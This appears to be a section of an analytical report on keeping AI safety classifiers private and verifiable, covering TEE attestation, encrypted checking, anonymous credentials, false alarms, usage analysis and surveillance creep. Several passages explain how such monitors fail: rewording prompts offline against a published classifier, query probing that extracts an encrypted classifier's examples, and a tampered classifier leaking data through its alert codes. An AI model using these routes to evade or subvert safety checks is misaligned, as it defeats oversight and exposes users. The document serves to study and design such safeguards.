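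Users need evidence that the provider runs the check it has described and not a more intrusive one. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prove that a particular check has run, since developers could advertise safety checks for an AI agent and then leave them out. The researchers ran the agent and an open-source checking program inside a TEE in Amazon's cloud. For each answer, the hardware signed a statement containing the program's fingerprint and a fingerprint of the question and answer together.

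A user's computer could verify the statement in about 5 milliseconds. The researchers tampered with the program, the statement or the answer 210 times, and verification detected every change. Using a trusted execution environment (TEE) made responses about a third slower and raised the server's cost from 1 cent to 19 cents an hour. A verifiable cloud could use the same method to prove which classifier had examined a prompt, and researchers could read the published code to see what else might leave the server.

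Another approach hides the text from the server that checks it. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, consider companies that pay an outside specialist to check what their AI agents are about to do. Suppose an office agent is allowed to read internal prices but should send a customer only the public quotation. To judge whether an email breaks this rule, the specialist needs the agent's instructions, the recipient and the text, so it may see the confidential prices even if it blocks the email.

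In SealCall, the company's software turns this material into a list of numbers and encrypts it. The specialist's server compares the encrypted list with encrypted examples of unsafe actions and returns encrypted scores. The company's software decrypts the scores and decides whether to send the email. In a typical configuration, each comparison took 0.176 seconds. SealCall scored 0.84 on F1, the combined measure of recall and precision, across 1,252 proposed actions.

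This design suits a company that wants protection from its own agent. It would not stop a malicious user, who would hold the decryption key and could ignore the result. To prevent deliberate misuse, a provider must keep control of the check, so a classifier inside its own TEE is more useful for that purpose.

### How much does a safety signal reveal?

Suppose the classifier can report eight categories of harm at four levels of severity, or no alert. The number of possible signals is:

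**8 × 4 + 1 = 33**

Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers:

**log₂ 33 ≈ 5 bits**

A 500-word prompt takes up around 24,000 bits in ordinary storage, nearly 5,000 times as much as a five-bit signal. The average signal contains less than five bits of information because most reviews end without an alert. If one review in 1,000 produces an alert, and all 32 kinds of alert are equally common, the average is about 0.016 bits.

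These averages are reassuring only for people who never trigger an alert. In the same example, any particular alert has a 1 in 32,000 chance of occurring, so the provider learns about 15 bits of information about one person when it receives one. The meaning of those bits matters most. Another job notice, OpenAI's *Researcher, Safety & Privacy*, lists suicide and self-harm among the risks that private safety systems should detect, alongside malware and bioweapons. A self-harm alert at the highest severity, attached to a named account, could reveal to the company something the user has not told their family.

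Narrower categories can make this worse. "Medical risk" might refer to almost anything, but "illegal abortion" reveals a great deal about a woman who lives where abortion is a crime. A provider may prefer narrow categories because they limit what the classifier looks for and make alerts more useful. But a prosecutor would prefer them too, and could ask for the alerts even if the conversations no longer existed. A month of daily signals could reveal far more than a single alert, such as a person's severity rating rising from week to week.

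Someone who tampered with the classifier could use its signals as a code. Each signal has 33 possible values, enough to represent any letter of the alphabet, so the software could spell out a name at one letter per review. A 16-digit card number would take 11 reviews. Sending fewer signals reduces this danger, but users mainly depend on outsiders inspecting the software that produces them.

### Can a provider ban someone it cannot identify?

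A provider that does not know whose prompt triggered an alert cannot close that person's account. Apple deliberately avoids knowing who sent a prompt to Private Cloud Compute. Anonymous credentials, tokens that prove a right to use a service without naming the user, can restore some control.

A provider could use the blind signatures described earlier to give each account 100 tokens a day, each of which allows one request. The provider would know who collected the tokens but not who uses them, and nobody could make more than 100 requests that day. Apple has issued limited batches of tokens for visiting websites since 2022. Mozilla (2026) praises the privacy these tokens provide and says they have shown that rate limits work, but objects that they depend on device attestation, in which the device has to prove what it is. People whose devices cannot do this may be unable to get tokens.

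*STAR* (2026) uses numbered slots instead. A user might have slots 1 to 100 for each day, each with a random-looking tag that the system calculates. Tags from different slots appear unrelated, so the service cannot tell that they came from the same person. If someone uses a slot twice, the tag repeats and the service can reject the second request. The TEE only has to create the tokens, while the service checks for duplicates.

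Bans are harder to enforce when a service doesn't know who is behind a request. For this reason, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft standard for software that visits websites, can support individual rate limits but not lists of banned users. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) proposes using anonymous credentials to limit traffic from AI agents and block abuse without tracking people. One type, called an Anonymous Credit Token, contains a balance of credits that the user spends. According to Cloudflare's *ACT Demo*, the server cannot tell who is spending the credits, but the issuer can still revoke a token, which reduces its value to zero.

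An AI provider might use a similar token, returning the user's remaining balance after each harmless request and withholding it after a serious alert. The user would lose access without the provider learning who they were, but the provider wouldn't know whom to refuse when it issued the next batch of tokens. If it issued tokens monthly, an attacker who lost the whole balance on the first attempt each month could still try 12 times a year with one account, and more often with several.

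When requests are unlinkable, the provider also can't combine evidence from several requests by the same person. In the earlier example, three suspicious requests out of 30 from the same account multiplied the odds of an attack by 76. Without that link, the provider has only separate alerts, each of which is weak evidence. A more elaborate credential could contain a hidden count of alerts, and the user could prove that the count was below a limit without revealing the count. This would help only if people could not easily obtain a second credential with a count of zero.

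*πCreds* (2026) suggests how a service might make that harder. A language model inside a TEE reads a person's private documents and issues a credential that confirms one fact about the person without disclosing the documents. The paper notes that language models are good at identifying anonymous people, and that this could help detect someone who returns under a new identity. A provider could then keep banned users out while learning little about everyone else. But the system meant to protect users' anonymity would contain software that can unmask them, so they would have good reason to worry about who controlled it.

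Some services hide the user's identity but let the provider read the prompt. The Open Anonymity Project's *oa-chat* uses a new access key for each chat session, so the provider cannot connect a session to a person or to their other sessions unless the text reveals the link. *ProxyGPT* (2024) sends questions through volunteers' browsers. The provider can still examine a harmful request in either system, but with ProxyGPT it might ban a volunteer who only passed the request on.

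### Should the classifier be public?

If the provider publishes the classifier, researchers can find out what it flags, but so can people who want to avoid it. Suppose one rewording in 1,000 gets a dangerous request past the classifier. Someone with a copy could try 3,000 rewordings at home, with this chance of finding at least one that worked:

**1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%**

The provider would receive no alerts and could not limit the number of attempts to defeat the checks. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that, because their method requires the checking program to be open source, a malicious developer can look for ways to defeat it and then present genuine proof that it ran. They warn users that proof of a check does not guarantee safety.

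OpenAI has published its gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers for download but keeps a more accurate one private. In October 2025, it compared them on a test that counted an example as correct only if the classifier made the right decision on every policy included. The larger downloadable model got 46.3% of the examples right, and the internal classifier got 52.2%. Publishing only the weaker classifiers helps other developers without giving attackers an exact copy of OpenAI's defences, but outsiders cannot inspect the classifier that matters most to OpenAI's users.

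Someone who can send an encrypted classifier enough queries may be able to work out its contents. SealCall returns a separate score for each example of an unsafe action. If the user's software submits a list with 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else, each score reveals the first number in one of the examples. With lists of 256 numbers, 256 such queries, each with the 1 in a different position, would reveal all the examples. Luo and colleagues accept this weakness because they trust the user's software, but a provider trying to catch malicious users could not accept it.

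A provider could show a secret classifier to selected auditors and put only its fingerprint in a public log. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies attestation to a similar problem, where people need evidence that an approved system assessed grant applications but should not see the model. The provider could also test the classifier inside a TEE and publish a hardware-signed score. Jin and colleagues describe a similar method, the attestable audit, which proves that a model has passed certain tests.

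A classifier could score well on tests and still flag every mention of an opposition politician, and no one would find out unless they examined the classifier or happened to test that name. The provider could reasonably keep the classifier's weights secret from the public if it published the list of categories and the code that limits what can leave the server. Users would then know the most a signal could contain, but they would still depend on auditors to find out what triggered it.

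### Who can correct a false alarm?

Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, an open-weight safety classifier from Meta, on a public set of chatbot conversations. It found only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its warnings were wrong. A provider's specialised classifier may do much better, but even an accurate one can produce mostly false alarms if misuse is rare. When the provider can read prompts, an employee can check the conversation and clear a user who was wrongly flagged.

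The provider could run a second, stronger model inside the TEE to review alerts. If the first classifier produced 1,000 false alarms and the second model cleared 90% of them, 100 would remain. But the same content often misleads both models. If 500 of the alarms came from realistic crime fiction or unusual medical work that always misled the second model too, and it cleared 90% of the rest, 550 would remain.

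Users could also appeal by sharing the flagged conversation, with a fingerprint to show that they had not edited it. But a person who has written about being suicidal, or about an abusive partner, may prefer losing the account to sharing the conversation.

Threats against other people are the hardest case. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI employees could at least read what Jesse Van Rootselaar had written and argue about whether to tell the police. If they had seen only the label "violence, high severity", they could not have told a plan from a story. Calling the police after every alert would put many innocent people at risk, but ignoring them all might lead to deaths.

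The provider could program the server to release a conversation to reviewers in a few defined emergencies. OpenAI already makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, and its job notice for safety researchers calls for "strict, auditable mechanisms triggered only by harm signals". Users would need to know the rule beforehand, and the provider should publish how often it was used and how often reviewers found a real emergency. There is a good case for such an exception when someone's life is in danger, but a classifier's mistake could expose an innocent person's conversation, so the provider could no longer promise everyone that its staff would never read their prompts.

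### How would anyone discover a new kind of misuse?

A classifier can detect only the kinds of harm its developers built it to detect. To find others, a provider can study conversations in groups. Anthropic introduced one method for this, Clio, in 2024. Claude first summarised each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then grouped similar summaries, and Claude described each group. Clio removed groups with too few people or conversations, so staff could study common uses of Claude without reading individual chats.

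Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although the individual conversations looked harmless. It also showed that Anthropic's existing classifiers had wrongly flagged some people for asking about combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons. But Clio needed readable conversations on Anthropic's servers, and safety staff with special permission could trace a suspicious group of conversations back to accounts. Users therefore had to trust Anthropic to enforce its own privacy rules.

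Google has moved a similar kind of analysis into TEEs. *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model interprets users' data inside the protected hardware. The system is already in use with Google's Recorder app. Outsiders can verify the software, and developers see only combined results. Differential privacy adds random noise to these results so that nobody can work out whether a particular person's data contributed to them.

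This works best for common activities. Suppose the software adds a random number between −10 and 10 to each total. If 4,000 people used a feature, the published figure would be accurate to within 0.25%. If three people had found a new way to get help with a weapon, the figure could be anything from −7 to 13. The protection that hides an individual patient also hides the first few attackers, as does removing small groups, which Clio does.

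A provider would therefore have to learn about rare, dangerous misuse from outside testers, victims or users willing to share their conversations. It could then update the classifier, but it could not search old prompts for earlier cases if the server had deleted them. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told CBINEWS that a system can detect behaviour over time only if it retains something. The provider could keep encrypted prompts for later automated searches, but this would give up much of the protection that Apple gets from deleting them.

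### Could the check expand to other harms?

Privacy advocates worry that once a provider has built a system to look for bioweapons, someone will want it to look for other things. Modern classifiers make that change technically easy. GLiGuard takes its category names and descriptions as input along with the text, and gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy as input for each decision. Changing what such a classifier looks for may require only new instructions, so a public log has to include those instructions, as Meta's does.

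Apple faced this objection in August 2021, when it announced a plan to detect known child sexual abuse images on iPhones. Before a photo was uploaded to iCloud, the phone would have compared its fingerprint with a list supplied by child-safety organisations. These fingerprints were designed to stay the same when someone resized or slightly altered a picture, unlike those used to identify software. Apple would have learned nothing about an account's matches until there were about 30. Its reviewers would then have looked at low-resolution copies and reported confirmed abuse.

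Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted the fingerprinting program from Apple's software and produced two unrelated images with the same fingerprint. Apple said that a second, secret check on its servers would catch such false matches. It postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. Apple later said it did so because scanning for one kind of content could open the way to mass surveillance, much as its critics had argued.

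Fourteen computer security experts, including Bruce Schneier and the cryptographer Ronald Rivest, argued in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021) that scanning on a user's device could give governments access to material the person had never shared. They also argued that criminals could learn to evade the scanning, while innocent people would remain exposed to errors and abuse. A promise to look only for child abuse images would offer little protection, because once the system existed, a government could demand that it search for other material.

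That last argument applies to classifiers inside a TEE. A government that can order a provider to report bioweapon requests might also order it to report plans for a protest, even though no employee would see the prompts. In one way a classifier is more dangerous than Apple's list, which was used to find copies of known images. A classifier can recognise ideas in wording it has never seen, and it can also misjudge them in more ways than image matching can.

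The comparison is weaker on where the search takes place. A classifier on an AI server examines only what the user or an agent sends, not everything on the phone, although this difference shrinks considerably when an agent sends the contents of a person's mailbox. The provider also has some responsibility for what its model helps people do, which is different from searching private photos that its technology did not create. Someone who objects can also use a local model, although its answers may be worse.

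A verifiable cloud could also make it easier to notice when a search is expanded. Outsiders could not tell which images Apple's list of fingerprints represented, but a provider can publish the categories it searches for in plain language and log every change. This safeguard fails if the provider keeps the instructions secret to make evasion harder, or if a government is willing to expand the search openly.

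The objections to Apple's plan, like EFF's objection to TEEs in WhatsApp, are stronger when companies add AI to private messaging than when a person chooses to ask a chatbot for help.
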